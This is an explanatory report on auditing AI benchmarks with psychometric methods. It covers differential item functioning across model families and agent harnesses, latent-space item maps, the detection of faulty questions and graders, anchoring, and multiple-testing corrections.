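Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much DIF affects rankings. They compared five families of models, including Llama and Qwen, on five question-and-answer benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, with no publisher's models in both, and used one half to find the questions that favoured particular families least. They ranked the other half on those questions alone, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

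Avoiding the questions with the most DIF changed the overall rankings little, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the five benchmarks. With random sets of the same number of questions and a similar mix of topics and difficulty, only 11% to 25% of these close pairs swapped. On the fifth benchmark, avoiding the high-DIF questions made no more difference than choosing questions at random.

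The advantages were partly repeatable. Of the questions in the top fifth for family effects in one half of the models, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. Two language models compared 250 of these questions with 250 similar ones, but neither topic nor wording clearly explained the effects. No family gained consistently from the change of questions. Zheng and Yang say their results don't justify removing the flagged questions, and recommend checking whether a close ranking holds when the questions change.

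### Mapping models and questions

A DIF test needs the auditor to define the groups in advance. A *latent-space item model* can look for patterns without them by placing every model and every question on a map:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model's ability + question's easiness − distance between them.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a benchmark of reasoning problems. If two models have the same estimated ability, the one closer to a question on the map is more likely to answer it correctly.

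Questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. For example, one BBH task consists of 250 yes-or-no questions. One model got all 122 "yes" questions right and all 128 "no" questions wrong, while another did the opposite. Their scores of 49% and 51% look almost the same, but a model would get either score by giving the same answer every time.

The answer format also affected which models did well on which questions. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues showed the models identical multiple-choice prompts and scored either the letter of an option or its full text. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly with letter scoring.

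These patterns can change a ranking considerably. Two of the BBH models answered 3,253 and 3,239 questions correctly, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. The researchers estimated how much each model's score depended on which answers happened to be correct. When they removed that part, one model fell from 396th to 814th place and the other rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

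The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. In the smaller experiment, a similar adjustment to the letter-scored results reduced their rank correlation with the text-scored results from 0.98 to about 0.9. The map is safer for finding questions worth reading than for correcting the ranking. An auditor of agent benchmarks could map systems and tasks in the same way, label each system with its harness, and check whether systems with the same harness lie near the same tasks.

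### Faulty questions

Sometimes the question itself is faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such questions by checking whether the results on each one fit the rest of the benchmark. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. The paper therefore calculates how strongly the results on each question correlate with those on every other question. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass will have a low or negative average correlation.

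Reviewers, including doctors and other specialists, then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had clear faults. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, and others had a faulty grader. One grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A prompt in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds scored better.

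About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest before the benchmark was corrected and in second place afterwards. Models answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, so a few wrongly marked answers can probably move one model past most of the others.

This method doesn't compare groups, but the faults it finds may still favour one group. For example, if a harness removed unnecessary zeros from answers, the grader that rejects "$7.00" would favour every system that used that harness. It therefore makes sense to correct faulty tasks before testing for DIF.

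The method needs many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. The method also assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it could flag a good task just because it is unusual, such as the only design task in a set of bug fixes. A subject expert should therefore make the final decision. Persuading benchmark owners to act may take longer. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that most of them accept the need for more reliable measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

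### When every task favours the same architecture

A DIF test compares each task with the rest of the benchmark, so it can't detect a bias that all the tasks share. Suppose a team and a single agent are equally good at the intended work, and each would solve 50% of the tasks on a fair benchmark. On the real benchmark, every task raises the team's chance of success by 15 percentage points. The team scores 65%, so the auditor compares it with single agents that also score 65%. Those agents are better at the intended work, but they solve each task about as often as the team does, so the test doesn't flag any tasks.

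A few fair tasks would make the result more misleading. The better single agents would outperform the team on those tasks, so the test might flag the fair tasks as favouring single agents.

The auditor needs to match systems using an *anchor*, a set of tasks from outside the benchmark that there is good reason to consider fair. This could be a sample of a company's past jobs, chosen by someone who sells neither architecture. The auditor has to judge the anchor's fairness from the tasks themselves, because the benchmark's results can't show it.

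Anchors from inside a benchmark can show which questions have changed in difficulty compared with the rest. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether translation causes such changes. Models do worse overall in some languages, so the researchers used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. After this adjustment, 48.3% of the other questions in a mathematics benchmark and 31.8% in a general-knowledge benchmark still differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. But if translation had made every question equally harder, the adjustment would have removed that effect.

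Another approach, called *purification*, is to drop the flagged tasks from the matching score and repeat the test. This helps when a minority of tasks are biased, but when most are, the test may flag the fair tasks instead, and dropping those would make the matching worse.

### Few systems and many tasks

With 300 tasks and a 5% threshold, an auditor could flag about 15 by chance alone. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tasks, giving 0.05 / 300, or about 0.00017. The task in the worked example, with p ≈ 0.046, would no longer count as significant. At the same success rates, the auditor would need about 120 systems instead of 40 to flag it.

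A less strict option, which Dhar and colleagues used, is to control the share of flags that are false. If that share is 5%, two out of 40 flags would be false on average. This is reasonable when the auditor plans to read every flagged task.

Systems that share a model make the problem worse. If 20 teams use only five models between them, and one of those models has memorised the solution to a task, every team that uses it may succeed. The 20 results then provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones.

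If the same models run in both architectures, the auditor can compare each model with itself. For each task, a sign test compares how many models succeed only in a team with how many succeed only as a single agent. With five models, even a 5–0 split gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. Reaching 0.00017 would take at least 14 models, all succeeding only in the same architecture. This comparison doesn't match systems on ability, so if teams are better overall, the auditor should look for tasks where their lead is unusually large.

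Few benchmarks cover enough systems to test each task separately. It is more practical to test a few groups of tasks, such as those with and without independent parts, and read individual tasks only in the groups that show a difference between architectures. The auditor should define the groups before looking at the results and check any finding on systems left out of the first analysis.

### Applying the method to agent harnesses

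Nobody seems to have published a DIF study of agent harnesses yet. The closest work splits a system's ability into separate parts for its model and its harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this with results from four coding benchmarks. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a part for the particular pairing:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + harness + pairing − task difficulty.

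Both studies give each task a single difficulty for all harnesses, so neither can show that a task is unusually easy for one of them. A DIF analysis would add a term for each combination of task and harness.

Those extra terms would be hard to estimate from the available SWE-bench Verified results, where 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more promising, because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one harness and most systems attempted each task five times.

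The auditor should also check the files for errors before running a DIF analysis. Bulut found a SWE-bench run with a reported score of 69.6% whose task-level file marked every task as failed. Including that run and another with a faulty file made the estimated variance of the pairing effect more than five times as large. In a DIF analysis, a file that wrongly marks every task as failed could make many tasks look unusually hard for one harness.

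An auditor could try the method now on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench*, an outcome matrix that covers 82 systems and 2,078 tasks, with results for a third of the possible combinations. At least eight models ran in each of Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, so the auditor could compare Agentless's fixed pipeline with agents that choose their own steps. With eight models, a sign test on one task can't give a p-value below 0.008, so the auditor would have to test groups of tasks. The auditor would also need logs of the runs to explain any differences, and the page doesn't include them.
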